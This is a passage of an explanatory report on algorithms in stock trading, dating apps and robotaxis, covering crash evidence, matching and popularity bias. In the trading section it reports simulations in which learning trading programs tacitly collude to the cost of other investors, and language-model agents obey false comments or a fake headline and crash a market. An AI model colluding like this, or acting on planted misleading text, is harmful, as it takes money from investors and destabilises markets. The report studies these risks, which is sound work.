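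This is good evidence that the high-frequency programs did not malfunction, but not that they were harmless. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price fell sharply, and the same selling can do more damage when few buy orders are left. A supervisor who compared each program only with its own past behaviour would have found nothing unusual.

#### Did the pause stop the crash?

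The five-second pause gave buyers time to return, and the price recovered straight after it. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the recovery. During the crash, some trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public data feed increasingly late, so traders saw old prices mixed with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they distrusted the data and returned when they could tell which prices were current. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and both explanations could be partly right.

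### Audit trails and trading pauses

Investigators could reconstruct the E-mini's fall because the contract traded on only one exchange, which gave the CFTC a record of every trade. Each record included the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second and which side had accepted the other's offer. The public could see prices and quantities but not the accounts. Kirilenko and colleagues could see the accounts because they had worked for the CFTC, which reviewed their results before release.

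These records left out orders that never led to a trade, and those orders are essential for detecting spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues had those orders, timed to the millisecond, but not the traders' identities. Shares were harder to investigate because they trade on many exchanges that kept separate records, and the CFTC and SEC staff relied partly on interviews. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows each order for American shares and options from placement to trade or cancellation. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the crash.

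Trading pauses came sooner, within weeks of the crash, when the SEC and the exchanges began a trial that stopped trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*). The SEC also banned stub quotes later in 2010. In 2013 a system called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace the trial. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price, set at 5% either way for most large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

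Trading pauses can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers find it hard to price a fund while some of the shares in it are not trading, so the pauses probably kept some buyers away.

### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it again loses the spread, which is the gap between the lowest price any seller will accept and the highest price any buyer will pay. If these prices are $20.02 and $20.00, buying and immediately selling 1,000 shares costs $20. Narrower spreads save money for pension funds and small investors.

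*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) tested whether algorithms narrow the spread. Simply comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading could mislead, because algorithms may be used more for shares that are already cheap to trade. The study therefore used a change at the New York Stock Exchange, which in 2003 began to publish its best prices automatically, starting with some shares and adding others over several months. Algorithms could make better use of the faster updates than people. As algorithmic trading in a share increased, its spread narrowed, most clearly for large companies, and its quoted prices contained more information.

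The data covered 2001 to 2005, and the researchers cautioned that firms might simply switch their programs off when prices fell sharply. Many firms did something similar in 2010. Brogaard and colleagues later found a similar difference between isolated and widespread shocks on the NASDAQ exchange. High-frequency traders on balance traded against violent moves in a single share's price, dampening them, but added to the pressure when several shares moved at once.

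Some of high-frequency traders' profit also comes at other traders' expense. Kirilenko and colleagues found that when these accounts bought more than they sold in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. They were probably buying from slower dealers who had not yet updated their prices. Such losses give dealers a reason to quote wider spreads, but the 2003 results suggest that algorithmic trading as a whole reduced trading costs for shares in large companies.

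### Crashes that last less than two seconds

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues looked for much smaller versions of the Flash Crash. They counted a crash or spike when a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds, which is too fast for a person to intervene. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the American market. They suggest that many algorithms with similar strategies were acting at once.

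Their data included prices but not the traders' identities, so they could not check this explanation directly. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) attributed most such events to single large orders that used up the waiting offers on several exchanges at once. A record of accounts would show whether there were many sellers, as the first explanation predicts, or one, as the second does. The harm is also hard to judge. Most of these movements reversed before an ordinary investor could notice them, but anyone whose order went through at the wrong moment lost money.

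### Learning to collude without an agreement

Trading algorithms could also harm other investors without causing a crash. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy in total, and they both pay the final price for all their shares.

- If each buys the amount that is best given what the other buys, they buy 3,333 shares each. The price rises to $106.67 and each earns about $11,100.
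- If both hold back and buy 2,500, the price rises only to $105 and each earns $12,500.
- If one holds back and the other buys 3,750, the greedier trader earns about $14,100 and the cautious one about $9,400.

Both traders earn more when they both hold back, although either could earn still more by buying more while the other holds back. Their restraint hurts the people they buy from, who receive $105 instead of $106.67 for a share worth $110, and it leaves the market price further from the true value.

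*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several well-informed traders face a similar choice. Each trader was a simple reinforcement-learning program, which tries different actions and learns to favour the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still earned more than they would have under competition, in one of two ways depending on the market.

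In markets where there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned a *price-trigger strategy*. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level that caution would produce. If the price moved far from that level, which suggested that one of them had cheated, they all traded aggressively for a while, which lowered everyone's profits. The threat of this punishment made cheating unprofitable.

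In markets with more random trading, or with prices that tracked information closely, the programs did not learn such threats. They became cautious because of a *learning bias*. Aggressive trading has more variable results, so it sometimes loses heavily through bad luck. A program may then stop trading aggressively and never learn that the loss was a fluke. After good luck, it continues and the luck averages out. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect, and over time the programs give up aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

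Less random trading strengthens collusion by price trigger, because cheating becomes easier to detect, but weakens collusion by learning bias, because fewer flukes mislead the programs. Price-trigger collusion takes money mainly from investors who trade without regard to new information about the asset, while collusion by learning bias takes it mainly from those who trade at random. Both kinds of collusion make the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

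#### Is it collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". The word means a secret, usually wrongful, agreement, but Dou and colleagues explicitly describe behaviour without "agreement, communication, or intent".

The objection is persuasive for learning bias, where each program trades too cautiously and would still do so if the others changed. It is weaker for price triggers, where the programs punish cheating much as members of a cartel would. Other investors lose money in both cases, whatever the behaviour is called. The name matters more in law, because competition authorities usually look for an agreement and would find none here. They would have to examine behaviour instead, for example by having one program trade aggressively on purpose and checking whether the others retaliate. Retaliation would suggest a price trigger,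 but its absence would not rule out learning bias.

All this evidence comes from a simulation, which Dou and colleagues describe as a proof of concept. Their simulated traders all used the same basic algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, although the researchers say this was not strictly necessary. They mention that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, had said high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input. Their study does not test whether this happens in real markets.

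### Traders built on language models

Newer trading agents use large language models, which can read news and commentary as well as prices. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the American brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. Evidence on how well the agents trade is uneven. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems and found an explicit account of transaction costs for only 47. These costs can wipe out the profits of an agent that trades often.

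An agent that trades well alone could still be dangerous in large numbers if its mistakes match those of other agents. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate each agent's trades into a part that corrects the gap between price and fair value and a remainder. If N agents' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

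(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance for one model was 0.021, and combining more models could not bring it below 0.010. With 100 agents, it would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if their remainders were independent.

More capable models had more similar remainders, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Using several suppliers may therefore help less than hoped. But the finding is based on 21 overlapping pairs formed from only seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

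#### When similar traders help and when they do harm

Ross and colleagues then put language-model agents into a simulated market for one asset, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The other participants traded at random. The price stayed closer to fair value as the researchers replaced more of the random traders with agents. With only agents trading, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The agents' similar behavior helped here because they were mostly right.

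They were right partly because the researchers gave every agent an estimate of the fair value, with some error added. Real traders must estimate it themselves. Random trading is also an easy baseline to beat, so the result does not show that language models would improve on the algorithms and professionals who set prices today.

In another experiment, all the agents read the same eight comments in each round, and every comment falsely claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high. This time, the average gap between price and fair value grew as agents replaced random traders, reaching five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the agents' trades moved the price towards fair value, compared with all of them when the comments were mixed and vague. The false comments told the agents to trade on a lower value, so the experiment measures obedience to bad advice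 as well as poor judgement.

The agents' similarity posed the same kind of risk in both experiments, but the quality of the information they shared differed. Competing news sources might therefore protect a market better than competing models. Cars that run the same software raise a related concern, since a single fault can appear in all of them at once.

Wang and Saxena simulated the kind of selling that worsened the 2010 Flash Crash. A crash of about the same size, 9.2%, grew to 17.3% when they added 400 agents that used a model inclined to sell when prices fall. When they showed three language models a single fake headline, all three sold everything they held. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash in every run because the agents all sold at nearly the same time. Limit Up-Limit Down, the trading pause that American exchanges use, did not start in any of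 300 runs. Automatic halts and strict loss limits prevented the damage when they worked independently of the language model. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described such a halt.

### What authorities said in 2026

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI in financial markets. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in those markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

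Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the Bank's most detailed account in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents responded to the same trigger in the same way, they could deepen a market fall. The Bank was considering whether markets need circuit breakers or "kill switches" to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) described this as a shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that the rules were sufficient.

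In October 2026, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's market regulator, published a survey of financial firms. Among those that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). These figures cover all of finance, so they do not measure how much trading the agents do. In November, the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in functions vital to the financial system was still limited.

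The Bank is therefore warning about herding that might happen, and it is using simulations to investigate. In Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, it has language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market to find out which design features lead them to herd. In the United States, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, 13 questions in June about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

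Real herding would be difficult to trace with the kind of records investigators used to explain the Flash Crash. Those records identified accounts, but thousands of accounts with different owners could be using the same model and the same news. The Financial Policy Committee wants firms to be able to tell which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. To detect shared errors, investigators would also need to know which model each system used and what information it had received.

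## Dating: how matching changes who meets

A dating service influences who forms a couple, because nobody can like or message a profile they never see. But it is only partly responsible for the result. Apps put people in touch who would otherwise never have met, users' own preferences determine whom they like and answer, and the ranking algorithm determines which profiles they see first. It matters which of these three causes an effect, because a service can change its ranking overnight but has much less control over what its users want. Most studies, however, measure all three together.

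### From swipes to suggestions

A user first sets limits, such as age and distance. The service removes profiles outside those limits, then estimates how likely the user is to be interested in each remaining person and how likely that person is to be interested in return. It shows the highest-scoring profiles first. The user likes some and skips others, and the service uses these choices in its next estimates.

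*Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes an early system of this kind, tested on data from a large Chinese site. It treats two users as similar in taste if they write to the same people, and as similar in attractiveness if the same people write to them. If Ana and Beth have both written to Carl, and Beth has also written to David, David is a plausible suggestion for Ana. The system combines these similarities into a "reciprocal score" for each possible pair.

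A match requires both people to like each other. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of liking one profile, whose owner has a 5% chance of liking the user back. For another profile, both chances are 30%. If the two people decide independently, the chance of a match is 3% with the first profile and 9% with the second, so a service designed to produce matches should show the second one first.

The large services describe their matching systems only in outline. Hinge, an app for people who want relationships, uses stated preferences, including ethnicity and religion, along with "dealbreakers" and past likes. In 2025 it introduced a deep-learning system to predict mutual interest. If a user skips a profile quickly, the system may treat similar people as poor matches too. Tinder, the market leader, favours people who are active, and active at the same time as each other.

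Tinder once gave users an Elo score, named after the chess rating. A user's score rose more when a highly rated person liked them back, according to Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019). Tinder has since dropped the score and now lists likes, "nopes", interests and location among its inputs. Hinge's then chief executive denied that the app had an "attractiveness score" in Ventresca's *Hinge’s CEO insists the app doesn’t have an ‘attractiveness score’* (2024). However, a system without such a score can still favour popular people, because it can safely predict that someone who has received many likes will receive more.

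### How early likes can decide later ones

Suppose two new profiles, A and B, are equally appealing, and 20% of the people who see either one like it. The service shows each to ten people, and by chance A gets three likes and B gets one. From then on, the service shows the two profiles a total of 100 times a day, divided in proportion to the likes each has received.

The next day A gets 75 showings and about 15 more likes, while B gets 25 showings and about 5 more likes. The totals are now 18 and 6, which is still three to one, so the split stays the same. After ten days A has about 153 likes and B about 51. With equal showings, they would have had about 103 and 101. Users were equally likely to like A or B, so the ranking turned a lucky difference of two likes into a difference of about 100.

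If A were even slightly more appealing than B, its share of the showings would slowly drift towards 100%, as in the urn model of police patrols.

A service could instead rank profiles by the percentage of viewers who like them. A's percentage would fall from 30% towards 20% as more people saw the profile, which would correct for its lucky start. But if the service showed only the higher-ranked profile, B would stay at 10%, because nobody would see B again. Lenders have the same problem, known as selective labels, because they can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Occasionally showing low-ranked profiles would correct the estimate, but users would get some less promising suggestions.

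### Popularity bias and the number of matches

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular users more often than others. Çeldir (2023), in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, found this bias in data from a major dating platform, where a user's chance of being recommended rose significantly with popularity. Popular users received far too many messages, and unpopular users were less likely to find a partner. Çeldir, Cho and Hwang published the study as *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*.

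Çeldir modelled a dating platform as a game between popular and unpopular users, and simulated it with a second model that predicted how real users behave. When reading incoming messages took users little effort, unbiased recommendations, which show everyone equally often, led to fewer matches and much less revenue. The recommendations that maximised revenue were more biased than those that maximised matches, although the two goals did not necessarily conflict.

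Some bias toward popular people can increase the number of matches. Suppose, for example, that users write to 40% of the popular people they see and 20% of the unpopular ones. Popular people answer 30% of their messages and unpopular people answer 50%. Then 100 recommendations of popular people lead to 12 matches, and 100 of unpopular people lead to 10. But popular people will probably answer a smaller share as their inboxes fill up. Once they answer fewer than 25%, recommending unpopular people produces more matches. Çeldir similarly found that popular users raised the number of matches only as long as they did not become "out of reach".

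The total also doesn't show who gets the matches. A service that counted only matches could report an improvement while more of its users got none.

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) discusses a different remedy, in which an app that shows A to B must also show B to A. If each user sees ten profiles, each profile reaches only ten people, however popular it is. This limits the exposure of popular users but may not help the least popular, because the algorithm might find nobody suitable for them and show them no profiles. Nobody has established how well the remedy works for these users.

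Popularity bias can also spread the effects of racial preferences. If many users skip profiles from one ethnic group, a ranking based on likes will show that group less often to everyone, including people who don't share the preference.

Direct evidence about rankings is scarce because the companies hold the records of who saw whom. Çeldir's data came from one platform, and the simulations predict the effects of other rankings without testing them on real users. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, the researchers want dating services to be more open about how their algorithms work. Most other studies infer the effects of online dating from surveys or marriage and health data.

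### More strangers, but not necessarily more mixed couples

American couples now meet online more often than in any other way. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) found that meeting online had overtaken meeting through friends by 2013 (cited in Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, *What Happens When Dating Goes Online*, 2026). *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) reports that the share of heterosexual couples who met online exceeded 40% by 2021, about four times its level in the early 2000s. These surveys don't show how different the couples would have been without online dating. Some of these people might have met the same partner through friends a year later, or married somebody very similar.

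People tend to pair up with partners who resemble them in education, race and other traits, a pattern called assortative matching or sorting. Preferences alone can produce it. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), whose work Büyükeren and colleagues summarise, used the profiles and interactions of 6,000 randomly selected online daters to estimate what users wanted in a partner. They then compared the users' actual matches with those the Gale-Shapley algorithm would have produced from the same preferences.

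The Gale-Shapley algorithm works in rounds:

1. Everyone on one side proposes to their favourite person on the other side.
2. Everyone who receives proposals provisionally keeps the best one and rejects the rest.
3. Those who were rejected propose to their next choice, and the rounds continue until there are no more proposals to make.

The algorithm's matches are stable, meaning that no two people would both rather be with each other than with the partners they have. Here the algorithm was only a benchmark, and the site did not have to use it. The real matches closely resembled the benchmark, which suggests that users mostly found the kind of partner their preferences predicted. If everyone prefers educated partners, for example, the most educated people will tend to pair up even if the site shows profiles in random order. A related paper by the same researchers found that race played a substantial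 part in users' preferences.

#### Two answers on interracial marriage

Hergovich and Ortega (2017), in *The Strength of Absent Ties*, argue that online dating makes societies more integrated. In their model, people used to marry within their social networks, which consisted largely of people of their own race. Online dating adds links to strangers, and even a few new links lead to rapid integration. They support the model with data from US states on interracial marriage and broadband adoption, which they use as a proxy for online dating. Broadband is a rough proxy because it also changes many other things.

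How much the new links matter depends on people's preferences. Suppose a woman knows 20 eligible men, 18 of her own race, and an app introduces her to 20 more, 10 of her own race.

| Her preference | Chance of a partner of another race without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| No preference by race | 10% | 30% |
| Three times as likely to choose any given man of her own race | 3.6% | 12.5% |
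| The same preference, and she filters the app by race | 3.6% | 2.3% |

In the last row, the app adds only the ten men of her own race, so it makes an interracial couple less likely. A ranking algorithm that learned her preference from her likes could have a similar effect without a filter.

Ershov and colleagues found a small effect in this direction. They compared US counties and estimated that a 1% increase in the use of mobile dating apps raised the share of same-race couples by 0.064%. If 90% of couples were of the same race, 10% more app use would raise the share to about 90.6%. Ershov and colleagues point out that their result contradicts Hergovich and Ortega, as well as a survey that Tinder commissioned in 2018.

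A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because places with many single people have more app users and fewer marriages anyway. Ershov and colleagues therefore used only the variation in app use that they could predict from use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. An app is more worthwhile when more people nearby use it, but the method assumes that use in those counties doesn't affect local marriages in any other way. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since neighbouring counties often have similar economies and cultures. The share of same-race couples can also change because existing couples split up, so the result doesn't only reflect who meets.

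Both findings may be right. Hergovich and Ortega's data come from a period that included dating websites, while the increase in same-race couples appeared with mobile apps between 2017 and 2023. Greater use of dating websites reduced sorting by education between 2002 and 2013. Those earlier websites relied on long profiles and questionnaires (eHarmony's had 258 questions), whereas apps rely more on photographs and location. But the rankings and the users also changed, and Ershov and colleagues cannot tell which change mattered.

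### Tinder's arrival at American colleges

The best evidence on how dating apps affect their users comes from Tinder's early marketing. The company promoted the app through fraternities and sororities, which are social clubs at American colleges. Its representative at Tufts University estimated in 2013 that 80% of fraternity and sorority members there had downloaded it, compared with 40% of undergraduates overall.

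Büyükeren and colleagues used surveys from 2008 to 2019 of about 1.1 million students at 500 colleges. They measured how the gap between club members and other students at the same college changed after Tinder's full-scale launch in summer 2013. Anything that affected all students at a college equally, such as a change in campus culture, would cancel out in this comparison.

| Outcome | Change among club members relative to other students |
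|---|---|
| Number of sex partners | 0.22 more on average |
| Had sex in the past 12 months | Up 3.1 percentage points |
| Living with a partner | No detectable change |
| Relationship problems | No detectable change |
| Mental health | Improved by about 0.03 standard deviations, more for women |
| Sexual assault | Up 2 percentage points, from an average of 8.7% |
| Chlamydia diagnosis | Up 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 1.3% |

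The improvement in mental health is small, and it occurred mainly among students who did not report a sexual assault. The researchers speculate that romantic attention improved students' self-image. More testing probably explains part of the increase in chlamydia diagnoses. The increase in reported assaults, however, is a serious harm that would not have shown up in average mental health.

Non-members also used Tinder, so they were an imperfect comparison group. Büyükeren and colleagues checked whether this distorted the results by gradually removing non-members at colleges where the clubs were large. The estimates barely changed, even when the remaining non-members came from colleges where only about 2% of students belonged to a club. In a separate comparison between colleges, non-members at colleges with many club members became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder arrived. Tinder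 may therefore have helped some students form lasting relationships, even though club members showed no such gain.

Sexual activity also became more unequal, especially among men, as a few students had many more partners. Popularity bias could produce this pattern, and Tinder was still using its Elo score in 2016, during the study period. Users' preferences could too, because an app lets far more people pursue the same few favourites. The study compares students with more and less exposure to the whole app, so it cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of the larger pool of potential partners. From about 2017, the results may also include the effects of Bumble, a rival app that recruited users in the same way.

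### Are couples who met online happier?

Cacioppo and colleagues (2013), whom Ershov and colleagues cite, found that married couples who had met online tended to be more satisfied than those who had met offline. Meeting online may not be the cause, because people who seek a spouse online may differ from those who don't, for instance in age, income or eagerness to marry.

Surveys of married people also leave out couples who have already separated, so one group can look happier than another only because more of its unhappy couples broke up. Suppose 100 couples met online and 100 met offline, and 70 in each group are happy. If 20 of the unhappy online couples divorce but only ten of the unhappy offline couples do, a later survey will find that 88% of the remaining online couples are happy, compared with 78% of the offline ones.

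Online dating does seem to have affected divorce rates. Ershov and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in the use of dating websites raised divorces by 0.50% the following year. Older users accounted for most of this rise, perhaps because it became easier to find somebody new. A 1% increase in the use of mobile dating apps lowered divorces by 0.33%, but it also lowered marriages by 0.40%, so divorces may have fallen because fewer couples married rather than because marriages improved. Apps for LGBTQ+ users, by contrast, raised marriage rates.

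The college study avoids some of these problems because it includes students whether or not they are in a relationship. Its finding of no change in relationship problems is more convincing than a comparison of married couples, but it covers college relationships and can't be used to predict how marriages will turn out. None of these studies isolates the effect of being matched by one algorithm instead of another.

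### AI matchmakers and writing assistants

Dating companies are turning to AI partly to win back users. The industry's worldwide revenue fell for the first time in 2025, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026). Some new products choose partners and others help with messages:

- Tinder's Chemistry recommends a selection of profiles and can, with permission, scan a user's photos for clues to their interests. It reached the United States and Canada in March 2026, as IBTimes UK reported in *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026).
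- Edge, from the gay dating app Grindr, assesses compatibility and recommends dates for $120 a month.
- Hinge suggests opening lines for conversations.

Executives have been more cautious about agents that replace the user. *Hinge’s CEO says dating isn’t something people should leave up to AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Justin McLeod, then Hinge's chief executive, expected AI to act as a coach or matchmaker rather than a stand-in. Spencer Rascoff, who runs Tinder and its parent company, Match Group, said in Semafor's *Why an anxious AI romantic now drives Match Group’s dating apps* that he did not expect people to leave the choice of a partner entirely to AI. Both men have a commercial interest in this view, since a general-purpose agent that found partners by itself could reduce the need for their apps.

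Tinder has also changed the goal of its ranking. The ranking used to balance likes, retention and revenue, and retention can conflict with users' interests because a happy couple no longer needs the app. Since July 2026, Tinder's new ranking has aimed only to maximise "sparks", which are conversations with at least six back-and-forth exchanges (DatingNews, *Tinder changed its algorithm to favor profiles likely to lead to conversations*, 2026). Tinder's analysis of millions of messages suggested that these conversations were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet (Umoh, *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*, 2026).

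The early figures are mildly encouraging. In August, the number of sparks was 2% higher than a year before, after a 4% fall in the second quarter. The share of users who had at least one spark was up 6%, while daily users were down about 1%. If that share is calculated from roughly the same group as daily users, about 5% more people had a spark, and each of them had about 3% fewer. Conversations would then be more evenly spread, the opposite of the effect of popularity bias.

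But the new ranking may not be the cause. The share of users with a spark was already rising before July, and Tinder was adding events and other social features at the same time. A better test would assign users at random to the old or new ranking and compare the two groups. Tinder had a good opportunity to run this test because the new system had not reached all its users by early September. However, the figures it released only compare one year with another.

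Sparks may also become a less reliable sign of interest. Tinder's staff use the measure to guide their work on recommendations and on helping users start conversations. If software writes more of what users send, more conversations could reach six exchanges without more people wanting to meet.

Hinge (2025) says its new recommendation system contributed to a double-digit percentage increase in matches, and DatingNews reports that Hinge's conversation starters produced 10% more likes during testing. These figures measure activity on the app. They don't include how many people went on a date, how many were still together a year later, or how many users the recommendation system left with no matches.

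## Driving: fleets of automated cars on public roads

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a car with no human driver, within limits such as a mapped area. In American cities most of these cars are robotaxis, which passengers hail with an app, and the best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google. The makers intend their cars to crash less often than human drivers do. The cars also have side effects, which fall largely on other road users and almost none of which show up in crash rates. Robotaxis can block fire engines, stall at junctions, change the flow of traffic and lead people to travel more.

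### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo regularly publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

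Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals on charts. Recalculating them from crash counts, and treating the human rate as exact, gives a reduction of 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The second interval is wider because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, when 58 would be expected at the human rate.

The human rate comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo raises the count of human injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

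The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash descriptions in reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified, even counting doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions.

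The table compares the two sets of results by crash type. The categories match only roughly.

| Crash type | Injury crashes in Waymo's comparison: expected from human drivers / actual | Difference in crash rate found by Teoh and colleagues (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| At junctions or at an angle | 404 / 15 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
| Front to rear | 169 / 88 | 70% lower (53% to 81% lower) |
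| One vehicle only | 72 / 2 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 / 7 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |
| With a cyclist | 65 / 9 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 / 8 | 60% lower (94% lower to 181% higher) |

The intervals for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are wide because these groups had only five crashes in total, so the IIHS study provides very little evidence about them. Waymo's larger numbers are more informative. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often than into human-driven cars, and the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

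### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Streetsblog USA (2026) called the average human crash rate a "way too low" bar for automated cars, since it includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this rate does not make a fleet "safe", but they defend the comparison because it reflects how people actually drive. Calculating a rate for sober, attentive drivers would require an estimate of how many miles they drive, which nobody records.

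*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a somewhat stricter test, a comparison of insurance claims covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% less frequent than those for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than those for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. So newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage, although both comparison groups may include drunk or distracted drivers.

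The choice of area matters more than the adjustment for unreported crashes, at least in San Francisco. Waymo's estimate for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two estimates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to dense districts where its cars are common. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower than 1.87, compared with the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for the city.

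Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an open airbag fell by as much as crashes with an injury. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

These figures may not hold elsewhere. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. Other companies' cars may also be less safe. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Waymo's record can't be used to judge that car's safety. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports,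 but it compares only the mix of crash types, which can't be used to work out how often the cars crash.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to produce useful evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

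e^(−rn).

Setting this equal to 5% gives n = ln(20)/r = 3.00/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, so driving that far without one shows, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

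The required mileage depends on the death rate for human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to 224 million miles. The requirement also rises with each death in the automated fleet's record. At the original human rate, a fleet needs 435 million miles if there has been one death and 578 million if there have been two.

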